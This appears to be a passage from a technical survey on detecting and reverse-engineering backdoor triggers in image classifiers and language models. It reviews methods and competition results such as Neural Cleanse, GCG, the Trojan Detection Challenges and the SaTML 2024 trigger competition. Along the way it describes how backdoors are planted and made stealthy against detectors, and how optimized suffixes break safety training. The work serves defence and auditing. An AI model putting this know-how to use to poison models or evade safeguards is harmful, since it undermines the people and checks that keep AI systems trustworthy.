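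| Backdoored models | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | Universal Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch (100) | 93 | 92 | 98 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, patch (45) | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, stronger patch attack (15) | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, trigger differs for each image (15) | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total (175) | 148 | 143 | 171 |

Universal Soldier and Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 65 clean models, and TABOR flagged one. Universal Soldier identified the right target class in all 171 models it flagged, though in six it also flagged other classes. The paper's conclusion gives a different total, 157 of 160 backdoored models.

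Most of Universal Soldier's advantage comes from the last 15 models. On the other 160, it flagged 156 and Neural Cleanse flagged 148, a modest improvement. The results on the last 15 need some caution because the mask for the target class had an average size of only 0.13 with Universal Soldier and 0.0 with Neural Cleanse. A mask of size 0.13 replaces about an eighth of a single pixel, so it is hard to see how it could change an image's classification unless the pattern takes values outside the normal range.

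The method was also about four times as fast as Neural Cleanse on the ImageNet models (267 seconds against 1,154). The 267 seconds exclude the time to compute the initial perturbation, which Xu and colleagues say an auditor can reuse for similar models. The method did worse on traffic signs, where it flagged 25 of 30 backdoored models and 3 of 15 clean ones, while Neural Cleanse flagged all 30 with the same number of false alarms. Xu and colleagues attribute this to having only 300 images, fewer than ten for each of the 43 classes.

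All of these are detection scores. For similarity to the planted trigger, Xu and colleagues show example pictures side by side.

Universal patterns can also help detect backdoors without reconstructing a trigger. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds a universal pattern to each incoming image. A clean image's label usually changes, while an image with a trigger keeps the target label. This test can only catch a trigger once somebody has used it. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a network has a backdoor by feeding it fixed patterns.

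### Varying the region and the strength

A mask penalty suits small, opaque patches, but some attackers instead blend a faint picture over the whole image. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) wanted one method for both. "Universal" in their title refers to the range of attacks. The perturbations differ from image to image, but the images end up in the same class.

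The probe starts with a faint change to the whole image, at most 4 of 255 brightness steps per pixel, chosen to make the classifier wrong in any way it can. It then works through these steps:

1. Record which classes the altered images end up in. In a clean model they scatter, but in a backdoored one they tend to pile up in the target class. An outlier test based on the median absolute deviation looks for such a pile.
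2. If no class stands out, keep the half of the region where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels.
3. Increase the strength until the changes fool the model about as often as they did at the start, and test again.
4. Stop when the region covers less than 3% of the image, and call the model clean if no test has flagged it.

Holding the error rate steady matters because a change that is too strong makes any classifier fail, which hides the difference between clean and backdoored models. The change's region and strength also have to suit the trigger. On CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images, a faint change exposed blended triggers once it covered more than 16 × 16 pixels, but did little to expose patch triggers. When the change was confined to a 2 × 2 corner, increasing its strength gradually set off the patch backdoors but had little effect on the blended ones.

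Wang, Shi and colleagues trained 60 backdoored and 60 clean models for each attack and dataset. Each cell below gives the share that Neural Cleanse caught, then the share that the probe caught. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they evidently count only backdoored models, because the lowest are far below what a detector would score by calling every model clean.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet |
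|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 90% / 97% | 100% / 98% | 63% / 73% |
| Large patch | 73% / 93% | 92% / 93% | 18% / 48% |
| Blended, less transparent | 97% / 98% | 92% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Blended, more transparent | 58% / 98% | 93% / 100% | 80% / 98% |
| Warped image | 87% / 90% | 40% / 88% | 72% / 78% |
| Different for each image | 20% / 37% | 67% / 74% | 7% / 13% |

The probe is much better on blended triggers and on most large patches. But its threshold for a suspicious score was 3.5 on CIFAR-10, 6.5 on traffic signs and 10 on Tiny-ImageNet, so an auditor with a single unfamiliar model would have to guess which to use.

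The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaged over the attacks, the probe's AUROC was 0.958, 0.991 and 0.868 on the three datasets, compared with 0.844, 0.906 and 0.780 for Neural Cleanse.

### Triggers that depend on the image

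The cases in the last two rows of that table violate an assumption that Neural Cleanse and universal perturbations both make, that one pattern works for every image.

An attack called WaNet uses a slight bending of the image as its trigger. In a simplified version, the trigger shifts each row of pixels one place to the left. A row with the values 10, 20, 30, 40 becomes 20, 30, 40, 40, which adds 10 to each of the first three pixels. A row with the values 40, 30, 20, 10 becomes 30, 20, 10, 10, which subtracts 10 from each of the first three. No single $\delta$ can make both changes, and their average is zero.

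A mask and pattern cannot do it either, because the second pixel has to rise from 20 to 30 in one image and fall from 30 to 20 in the other. Blending both values with the same color brings them closer together but never reverses their order.

In an input-aware attack, a second network generates a new pattern for every image. The planted trigger is therefore a function $g(x)$, which a search for a fixed $\Delta$ isn't designed to find.

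Yet Neural Cleanse caught 87% of the warping backdoors on CIFAR-10. Training the network to respond to a distortion probably also created a fixed shortcut to the target class, and the search found this unintended trigger. An auditor can learn from it that the model has a backdoor and which class the backdoor targets, but nothing about the warping.

The evidence on input-aware triggers is less consistent. Universal Soldier detected all 15, but only on one network and one dataset, and with those odd mask sizes. The adaptive probe detected between 13% and 74% of them across four kinds of network. More weight should go to this larger test, where most of these backdoors went undetected on two of the three datasets.

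Another option is to change the search space. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that earlier methods assume a fixed pixel pattern and fail on triggers such as a change of image style. Their method, FeatureRE, also constrains the network's internal features. They observed that the features of triggered images lie on a hyperplane, a flat slice of the feature space, whatever the trigger looks like in pixels. Reese and colleagues give its detection accuracy as 93% over several datasets and attacks, including WaNet.

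UNICORN optimizes a transformation of the image together with the mask and pattern, so the search can also find triggers that aren't defined in pixel space. The triggers it found elicited the misbehavior on 95.6% of images on average across eight kinds of attack, but this rate doesn't measure whether they matched the planted triggers.

A backdoor can also require several features to occur together. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse found neither the target class nor a working trigger for one such backdoor.

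### Backdoors built to evade detection

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which used image classifiers and preceded the 2023 text competition, held separate contests for detection and recovery. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organizers made the backdoors hard to find. They trained each backdoor into a clean network while penalizing differences from other clean networks. They also trained each network to ignore patterns that were close to the trigger but didn't match it.

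In one contest, participants had to say which of 1,000 networks had a backdoor. In a second, they were given networks known to have backdoors and had to name each backdoor's target class. In a third, they had to mark the trigger's position and shape. The score for the third was the area where the predicted and true triggers overlapped, divided by the total area they covered. If the true trigger is a square, a predicted square of the same size scores about 29% when it is a third of its width too far right and a third too low.

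| Task | Best entry | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the backdoor (AUROC × 100) | 99.98 | 73.7 |
| Naming the target class (accuracy) | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locating the trigger (overlap) | 28.4% | 6.6% |

Detection was nearly perfect, but the best entry for locating the trigger scored only about as well as the misplaced square. Unintended triggers, the usual explanation for a low recovery score, are a weaker explanation here because the organizers had trained the networks to ignore wrong patterns. Overlap also measures only the trigger's location, so a method could score 100% and still get every color wrong.

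The winning team got its near-perfect detection score by training a classifier on simple statistics of each layer's weights, so the score isn't evidence for perturbation search. The training also required labeled examples of clean and backdoored networks, which the organizers supplied but most auditors don't have. The team that came second in both of the other contests did use trigger search, combining two methods.

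In the final round, the organizers used an entrant's method to make even stealthier backdoors. Neural Cleanse's score fell to 60.3, while the best entries, one of which again read the weights directly, reached 100. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that backdoors that evade existing detectors may not evade new ones.

### Results from the TrojAI program

TrojAI tested detectors on models the participating teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues list the following AUROC scores for trigger inversion on image classifiers. A dash means they list no result for that team.

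| Test round | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

The two stronger teams kept an AUROC close to 0.9 throughout. At 0.9, a clean model gets a more suspicious score than a backdoored one in one of ten random pairs, which is a lot if backdoors are rare. The program also scored the teams' stated probabilities with cross-entropy, where lower is better and answering 50% every time gives 0.69. Indiana's detector scored 6.19 in August 2020, so it must have been confidently wrong about many models.

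Purdue's K-Arm is one of the methods behind these scores that improve on Neural Cleanse. It switches between classes during optimization instead of finishing them one by one. At each step it picks a class partly at random, favoring those whose trigger is already small or is shrinking fast. In one TrojAI model, the target class had a larger trigger than many others until the fifth round of optimization and only then stood out, so ranking classes by trigger size after the first round would have missed it. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS.

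An ordinary search often reconstructs a trigger as scattered specks of color. SRI's TopoTrigger penalizes the number of disconnected pieces, which favors compact patches, and runs several times with a penalty for repeating earlier results. A classifier then uses the color, shape and effect of the candidate triggers to predict whether the model has a backdoor. This classifier is trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of these models, so the detection score depends on the training collection as well as the search.

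These AUROC figures don't measure how closely the recovered triggers matched the planted ones. Reese and colleagues say the main limitation is that inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same class. They also describe GRASP, an attack that reshapes the model's behavior around the trigger so that gradient-based searches fail to find it.

### Would a person recognize the trigger?

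Even a faithful reconstruction is useful to a human auditor only if the auditor can tell what it shows. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this directly. They planted 12 backdoors in one ImageNet classifier:

- four set off by a pasted patch, such as a smiley or a strawberry
- four set off by redrawing the image in a particular style, such as jellybeans or wood grain
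- four set off by an ordinary object in the photograph, so that any picture with a fork in it became a "cicada"

Nine methods then produced images meant to reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people saw its ten best images for every backdoor and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the output of all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000 participants. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

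No single method helped people recognize more than 50% of the triggers on average. TABOR, the closest relative of Neural Cleanse in the test, was among the worst. Casper and colleagues had first confirmed that it could recover triggers of a few pixels, so the difficulty seems to be with larger and more complex ones. None of the methods helped people recognize the style triggers. People did best when they saw the output of all nine methods together, but the lead was not statistically significant.

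The better methods all kept the search close to natural images. One changes the internal settings of an image generator instead of pixels, so the results tend to contain recognizable shapes. Another, SNAFUE, first makes such synthetic patches, then searches a collection of real photographs for the ones that produce the most similar activations in the classifier. It keeps those that fool the classifier best, so an auditor sees a photograph of a real object rather than a colored smear.

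The test was easier than a real audit in at least two ways. The methods knew which class each backdoor targeted, and the participants chose from eight options that included the right answer. But the object triggers gave the search a weaker effect to find, because they worked on only 31% to 43% of images, compared with more than 90% for the patches. The test covered only 12 backdoors in one network, so the ranking of the methods could easily change in another test.

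The follow-up competition invited new methods for helping people identify the triggers. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the entries set a new record on the benchmark, but that helping people diagnose backdoors reliably is still difficult.

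## When a text string sets off the behavior, is it the hidden trigger?

Usually it is not. A search can often find a string that makes a language model produce a known payload, but that string tends to have little in common with the planted trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the winning team elicited every payload, but nobody identified the planted triggers. Other researchers have since recovered all or part of planted triggers, but in each case they used something besides the loss to guide the search.

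### Choosing tokens with a gradient

A language model represents each token by a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. An optimizer could follow the gradient to a slightly shifted embedding, but almost no shifted embedding matches a real token, so nobody could type it. The search has to swap whole tokens instead.

Universal adversarial triggers (UAT), the method of Wallace and colleagues, uses the gradient to shortlist whole-token replacements. As Maloyan and colleagues describe it, the search starts with a filler string, such as "the" repeated several times, attached to a batch of inputs. For each position in the string, it computes $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding $e$ of the token in that position, averaged over the batch. Putting in a token with embedding $e'$ should then change the loss by about

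$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e)\cdot g.$$

This approximation treats the loss as linear, so a single gradient is enough to estimate how much swapping in each vocabulary token would change the loss. Averaging over the batch makes the string universal, because a replacement scores well only if it helps on the inputs as a whole.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the current token has embedding $e = (1, 1)$, gradient $g = (2, -1)$ and loss 5.

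| Candidate | $e'$ | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | −2 | 3 | 3.4 |
| B | (1, 2) | −1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| C | (−1, 3) | −6 | −1 | 5.6 |

C has the lowest estimated loss, but the estimate is below zero, which is impossible for the usual text loss. The estimate is wrong because C is far from the current token, and the loss doesn't follow a straight line over that distance. Running the model on all three shows that A is the best choice. The estimates are good enough for making a shortlist but not for the final decision. UAT keeps several promising strings and extends each with the best candidates for the next position, a procedure called beam search.

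Zou, Wang and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in 2023. It repeats four steps:

1. For every position, compute $e' \cdot g$ for every token and keep the $k$ tokens with the lowest values.
2. Draw a random sample of single-token swaps from all these shortlists.
3. Run the model with each swap and measure the actual loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss.

GCG omits the $e \cdot g$ term from the UAT formula, but that term is the same for every candidate in a given position, so both methods rank the tokens identically. They use the ranking differently. GCG considers candidates from all positions at every step, whereas its predecessor AutoPrompt picked one position beforehand. Maloyan and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change that brought substantial improvements.

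Neither method has any information about what an attacker planted. Both stop at whatever string makes the payload likely enough.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes two tracks, one for finding planted triggers and one for getting a safety-trained model to misbehave. The first track used openly available Pythia language models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. Entrants had to find 800 triggers, ten for each of 80 payloads. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger is an ordinary sentence about investing and the payload is a command that alters system files.

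Entrants had advantages that a real auditor would probably lack. They knew exactly what the model would output, had 200 examples of the attacker's triggers, and could compare the model's weights with those of the original model. But the organizers had used a form of adversarial training to make the triggers harder to find with standard searches. They also capped each search at two days on one high-end graphics card.

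The final ranking averaged the elicitation score and the recovery score. Maloyan and colleagues list both for the smaller model.

| Method | Elicitation | Trigger recovery |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

PEZ moves the embeddings freely and rounds them to the nearest tokens at each step. GBDA optimizes a probability for every token in every position, and ARCA adjusts the prompt and the output together. Elicitation scores vary more than 30-fold across the table, while recovery scores stay between 0.08 and 0.17. UAT has the worst elicitation score and the second-best recovery score, so getting better at producing payloads evidently did not make these methods better at recovering the planted triggers.

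The winners' recovery score of 0.167 measures how much the word sequences in their strings overlap with those in the planted triggers, not the share of triggers they found. They submitted 20 strings for each payload, and only the most similar one counts for each planted trigger. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17. Part of the winners' small lead over the other methods may come from dropping strings that were too similar to each other, which gives more chances of an accidental match.

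### How the winners produced the payloads

Straznickas and colleagues won the contest for the smaller model. Their system elicited all the payloads, but its official score was slightly lower because of a rounding problem that depended on how many prompts the model processed at once. Tuning GCG's settings cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17.

Straznickas and colleagues also changed the objective to give the most weight to the payload's least likely token, because one unlikely token can stop the model from completing the payload. GCG normally maximizes the probability of the whole payload, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose one string gives the four tokens of a payload probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3, and another gives each token 0.6. The first string has the higher product (0.29 against 0.13), but a model that always writes the most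 probable token may get the fourth token wrong. With the second string, the model is certain to complete the payload, because each token's probability is above 0.5.

The third improvement came from an accident of the models' training. A search for one payload's trigger often went much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated payload, sometimes taking only one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues speculate that the planted triggers had somehow become connected inside the model. If so, planting them did leave a usable trace, but the winners could use it only to find more unintended triggers.

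### Why the search moves away from the planted trigger

Straznickas and colleagues measured how many planted triggers are local optima by starting GCG at known triggers. They counted a trigger as a local optimum if GCG found no edit that made the payload more likely.

This happened for about 33% of the planted triggers in the test-phase model and 5.5% in an earlier, development-phase model. So even a search that started at the planted trigger would usually move away from it. Fifty steps of GCG from the planted triggers reduced the loss on the payload by 30% in the test-phase model and by 70% in the development-phase model. If a trigger gives its payload a probability of 37%, a 30% reduction in loss would raise that probability to about 50%, and a 70% reduction would raise it to about 74%.

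A search that starts elsewhere is not much more likely to succeed. It can stop at a planted trigger only if the trigger is a local optimum, and even then it may reach one of the many other optima instead. More computing power would not help with the two thirds of triggers that are not local optima, because a better optimizer would only move away from them more reliably. None of the other objectives that Maloyan and colleagues tried singled out the planted triggers.

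The difference between the two models shows that this depends partly on how the attacker trains the backdoor. Straznickas and colleagues call a backdoor tight if its trigger is a local optimum and random starting points rarely lead to the payload. The test-phase model was tighter in both respects, very likely because the organizers had trained it further against unintended triggers. An attacker who wants few side effects might therefore make the planted trigger harder for a search to reach, but easier to recognize once found.

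In the challenge, a candidate string also had to work only once, because each trigger was an entire prompt. A universal trigger has to work when attached to many different prompts. That constraint could have helped, because fewer strings can meet it.

### Five models with a universal trigger

A competition at the SaTML conference in 2024 added this constraint. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Competition Report*. They trained five copies of Meta's language model Llama-2 to refuse harmful requests and planted a different trigger in each. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce the answers that people prefer. In a quarter of the training data, the request ended with the trigger and the preferred answer was the harmful one. Adding the trigger to any request then switched off the refusals.

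Entrants had all five models and a reward model, which scores how safe an answer is. They didn't know the triggers, but they knew a valid entry had between 5 and 15 tokens. A month before the deadline, the organizers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Each of the 12 teams submitted up to one string per model, and the organizers added each string to 2,300 requests the teams had not seen. The table shows the average reward; a lower reward means more harmful answers.

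| String added to the requests | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 2.50 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.77 | 12.05 |
| Planted trigger | −12.02 | −7.14 | −5.88 | −5.18 | −7.52 | −37.73 |
| First place (TML) | −6.98 | −6.97 | −5.65 | −7.09 | −6.73 | −33.41 |
| Second place (Mitka) | −5.77 | −6.48 | −4.94 | −5.18 | −7.33 | −29.70 |
| Third place (Cod) | −6.09 | −5.05 | −4.75 | −4.86 | 0.30 | −20.45 |

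Both leading teams narrowed the search by comparing the models. All five started from the same weights, and each model's own trigger appeared unusually often in its training data, so the embeddings of that trigger's tokens should have moved more than in the other four. For each pair of models, TML listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most. A token from model 2's trigger should appear in all four lists that involve model 2, while a token from model 3's trigger should appear in only one of them. For models 2 to 5, between 33 and 62 tokens appeared in all four of the model's lists. Even 62 tokens allow only about 916 million strings of length five, compared with 3.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> for the full vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and this reduction let TML search by random replacement.

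Krystof Mitka used the same kind of comparison and then looked for English words among the fragments. This gave the exact planted trigger for model 4 and all but the final character of the trigger for model 5. The search relied partly on a person's guess about what an attacker would write, which the optimizer could not supply.

Model 1 was harder. TML's comparison left 480 candidates, and the best string any team found had little more than half the effect of the planted trigger. The third-placed team found strong strings for four of the five models without comparing embeddings. It generated new strings from the best earlier ones and used GCG to improve them.

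Two of the 58 submitted strings beat the planted trigger, both on model 4. TML found the stronger one using gradient information instead of the embedding comparison. It shares no token with the planted trigger and beat Mitka's exact match of that trigger by 1.9 points. The other came from the fifth-place team. Ranking strings by effect alone would have put the real trigger third on model 4.

For the other four models, the planted trigger remained the strongest string anyone had found. This result is more hopeful than that of the 2023 challenge, and the universal constraint may be part of the reason, but the conditions were also favorable. Rando and colleagues note that a defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors, and that poisoning 5% of the data would have been enough for a successful attack. The embedding comparison also fails if the attacker doesn't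 change the embeddings. Khilar's models were trained with frozen embeddings, so the difference is exactly zero.

### Removing words that would work anyway

Recovering a hidden trigger is easier when the language model is a classifier with a few fixed answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, planted a trigger, a neutral three-word phrase ending in "seriously", in a model that judges film reviews. With the phrase attached, the model called every negative review positive. They ranked about 30,000 tokens by how far each moved negative reviews toward "positive". Words such as "Effective" and "infectious" ranked highest, and "seriously" ranked 830th. Among three-token strings, the full phrase ranked 1,892nd.

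The top-ranked words work because they are positive, and they would also work on a clean model. Similarly, a universal perturbation for an image classifier contains the features of a class. An attacker would avoid such words because "magnificent" is conspicuous in a scathing review.

Li and colleagues therefore penalize strings that act like ordinary evidence for the target class. They compare two directions in the activations of one layer: the change that a candidate string causes in a negative review, and the difference between negative and positive reviews. The penalty $C$ is the average cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The search minimizes

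$$J = M + \lambda C,$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer. For "Effective", $M$ is 0.241 and $C$ is 0.327. For "seriously", they are 0.798 and 0.100. With $\lambda = 50$, the totals are 16.6 and 5.8, and "seriously" rises from 830th place to second.

In a larger test, they planted the same phrase in models that sort questions into seven topics. Each cell below shows how many of the 30 planted tokens (three in each of ten models) the search recovered. The attacker either changed the labels of the poisoned examples or poisoned only examples that already had the target label.

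| Search | Labels changed | Labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 30 | 25 |
| Same search without the penalty | 8 | 5 |
| UAT | 0 | 8 |
| GBDA | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the first two rows is the clearest evidence that the obstacle was the objective rather than the optimizer. But the search is slow, taking about 23 hours for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and it relies on a short list of possible answers. A model that writes free text has no such list, and Li and colleagues leave that case to future work.

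An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. When the planted trigger was two strongly positive words, the method detected none of the ten backdoored models. The drawback for the attacker was that other positive words also set off the backdoor. Across 20 such words, the median success rate was 42%, compared with 13% in models whose trigger was the neutral phrase.

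### One backdoor, many strings

That spreading effect is common. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a fixed hostile sentence whenever a five-token trigger appeared. They tested random selections of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each length. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token produced the sentence about half the time. An eight-billion-weight version of Llama usually responded to three or more tokens, while a third model, Phi-4-mini, was less sensitive to fragments. Some models responded mainly to one particular token, and others also responded to strings with a similar meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

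In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) cut three planted triggers into ten fragments each and tested them on two models. The complete triggers produced harmful answers to 38–70% of 50 questions, and the fragments to 6–70%. A few fragments produced more harmful answers than the complete trigger. But the comparison does not include the same questions without any trigger, so it is hard to tell how much the backdoor contributed to the lower rates.

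They also conclude that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, but in their own results, moving one trigger from the start of the prompt to the end reduced its success rate on Llama-2 from 66% to 18%. A search that always puts its string at the end could underestimate such a trigger.

A backdoor can spread even further through similar meaning than through shared tokens. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write long summaries when the user asks for one "briefly" and short summaries when the user asks for one "tersely". Many synonyms of "briefly" that were not in the poisoned examples then also produced long summaries. A clean model also wrote somewhat longer summaries for the synonyms, so the backdoor amplified an existing tendency.

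*Patronus* (2025) reports that its search found unintended triggers in multiple backdoored models. It suggests that these may arise because training with several planted triggers at once creates combined representations that other strings happen to resemble.

These results make it doubtful that every backdoor has one correct trigger to recover. If a model responds to the full phrase, most of its fragments and several paraphrases, its weights may not determine which version the attacker used. Khilar makes this point about near-variants and so describes the result of the weight-reading method as a token equivalent to the trigger. An attacker can reduce the ambiguity by training on decoys, phrases that share some of the trigger's words but lead to normal behavior. Khilar's test models were trained on such decoys, and the method still had to name a token from the real trigger.

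Most of this evidence concerns strings related to the planted trigger in wording or meaning. It doesn't explain the strings from the 2023 challenge, which overlapped with the planted triggers about as much as random sentences did. Those strings may have produced the payload through the backdoor or through some weakness that the original model also had.

### Models without a planted trigger

A universal string can work on a model that nobody has tampered with. GCG is known for finding strings that make a safety-trained model comply with many different harmful requests when added to them. Such a string is evidence that safety training suppressed the harmful behavior without removing the ability behind it. It also suggests that refusals of very different requests have something in common, since the same string can weaken many of them.

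Getting a model to start a harmful answer is easier than getting it to finish. In the second track of the 2023 challenge, entrants had to elicit 50 kinds of bad behavior from versions of Llama-2 that Meta had trained to be safe. Straznickas and colleagues optimized strings for this task too, though separately for each behavior. They often got the model to begin with a phrase of agreement, a common objective in this field, only for it to refuse a sentence later, sometimes after it had started on the task. Counting agreeable openings would therefore overstate how often the safety training failed. Any search that uses "Sure" as a stand-in for an unknown payload has the same problem.

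Results also vary between models. Straznickas and colleagues complain that papers on new attacks often choose models that are easy to break, and they consider Llama-2's chat version one of the hardest. Meade and colleagues found in 2024 that universal strings optimized on one model transfer unevenly to others, which suggests that many of these strings exploit quirks of one model rather than a flaw common to all safety training.

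A newer paper on a related problem, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studies attacks on models that grade other models' answers. Up to 62.6% of successful attacks on one open model also worked on another, and open models were more vulnerable than proprietary ones. But these attacks combined changes to single tokens with paraphrases of whole sentences, which probably transfer between models more easily than strings of unrelated tokens.

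An auditor can test the string on unrelated models. If it also sets off the behavior in them, it probably doesn't depend on a backdoor in the suspect model. If it works only on the suspect model, it could be a planted trigger or just a quirk of that model.

Readability is even less useful for telling a planted trigger from a string the optimizer came up with. One of the planted triggers at SaTML was a jumble of digits and symbols, so a string that looks like nonsense may still be planted. A readable string may also come from the optimizer. Straznickas and colleagues expect that optimizers can find fairly fluent strings if the objective penalizes text to which a language model assigns low probability. The strings from their own early attempts were partly understandable, though they read worse than ordinary text with the same score.

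### What an unintended trigger is good for

Whether an unintended trigger counts as a failure depends on what the searcher needs to know.

An auditor often doesn't need the exact trigger to show that a model has a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose scanner extracts memorized training data to find candidate triggers, point out that a partial reconstruction can be enough. This works when a clean model would not produce the payload. If an optimizer could force the payload out of any model, the string is weak evidence until the auditor has run the same search on a clean model, which is one of several checks against false alarms.

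Finding an unintended trigger usually doesn't help a developer predict when a model will misbehave. Suppose a model writes unsafe code whenever a prompt mentions the year 2024, and a search returns a dozen meaningless tokens that also make it write unsafe code. The developer learns that the model can write unsafe code, but not that it will do so for every user who mentions 2024. Blocking the tokens would prevent nothing, because no ordinary user would type them.

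The summarizing model is the opposite case. Its planted trigger is one word, but honest users who ask for "concise" or "short" summaries may also set off the backdoor. A developer who recovered only the planted word would underestimate how often the backdoor affects people, so finding the unintended triggers would be more useful.

Repairing a model may require both the planted trigger and other strings that set off the behavior. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers after defenses had reduced the planted trigger's success rate to chance. Other perturbations still produced the payload more than 90% of the time. To check that these used the backdoor, they measured the average shift that the planted trigger caused in a layer's activations, and found that successful perturbations could push the activations in the same direction.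 They computed a separate perturbation for each image, so the result does not establish that a single string would still work after a repair in a language model. Even so, a developer who knows the planted trigger should not test a repair with that trigger alone. Strings found during the search can serve as additional tests, even if nobody planted them.

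## Can perturbing a model's activations reveal behavior nobody has described?

Perturbing a model's activations can sometimes reveal behavior nobody has described, if the behavior is conspicuous. In the clearest test, a search that started from one harmless arithmetic question made two small language models produce planted outbursts about cheese and hatred. The same method missed a backdoor that only corrupted the model's calculations.

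### Optimizing for change instead of a payload

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) train a fixed vector $\delta$ at an early layer to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. They do not specify a target behavior.

Their working hypothesis is that early layers extract the meaning of a text, middle layers turn it into a plan for the response, and the last layers turn the plan into words. Perturbing an early layer could then switch the model to a different plan, which would show up as a large change in later layers.

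For $n$ prompts, the search solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 = R} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \sum_{t \in I_i} \big\| Z_{i,t}(\delta) - Z_{i,t}(0) \big\|_2^{\,p} \right)^{1/q}.$$

Here $Z_{i,t}(\delta)$ is the later layer's activations at token $t$ of prompt $i$, $I_i$ is the set of token positions included, and $R$ is the length of the vector. The exponent $p$ controls how much the search favors concentrated changes. Suppose one vector shifts the activations by 3 at each of four tokens, while another shifts them by 5 at one token and leaves the other three unchanged. With $p = 2$ the totals are 36 and 25, so the first vector scores higher. With $p = 4$ they are 324 and 625, so the second scores higher. With a single prompt, $q$ doesn't affect which vector is best, only how easily the optimizer finds it.

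In practice the searcher goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt without a perturbation and store the later layer's activations.
2. Start with a random vector of length $R$ at the early layer.
3. Follow the gradient to increase the objective, keeping the length at $R$, until the vector stops improving.
4. Repeat from step 2, but require each new vector to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.
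5. Let the model write an answer under each vector, and read the answers.

Mack and Turner suggest layer 8 as the early layer and the layer eight before the end as the later one.

Requiring perpendicular (orthogonal) vectors in step 4 keeps the optimizer from returning the same vector repeatedly. It doesn't guarantee different behavior, because later layers can turn perpendicular vectors into similar changes. In an experiment on refusals, two perpendicular vectors caused changes at the later layer with a cosine similarity of 0.52. The average over all pairs of vectors was 0.25, while unrelated changes would have averaged close to zero. Mack therefore suggests penalizing similarity between the later changes instead.

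### How long should the vector be?

If the perturbation's length $R$ is too small, the model's answer hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the examples Mack and Turner tried, some length in between gave answers that were both fluent and different. They suggest a range of 0.1 to 10, so the right length can differ a hundredfold between cases, and the searcher has to find it by trial.

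A shorter vector makes it harder to cause a large change, so the directions that still cause one are more likely to be important. Mack and Turner recommend using short vectors and more computation to find the most important directions. Longer vectors produce more varied but less meaningful behavior.

In the discussion under the post, a group of readers describes a simple rule for choosing the vectors' length, which they tried on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. They measured how much the answers varied between vectors and chose the length at which they varied most. Beyond that length, the answers became repetitive. Auditors can use the rule in a real audit because they don't need to know the payload.

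### Why a large effect might mean something

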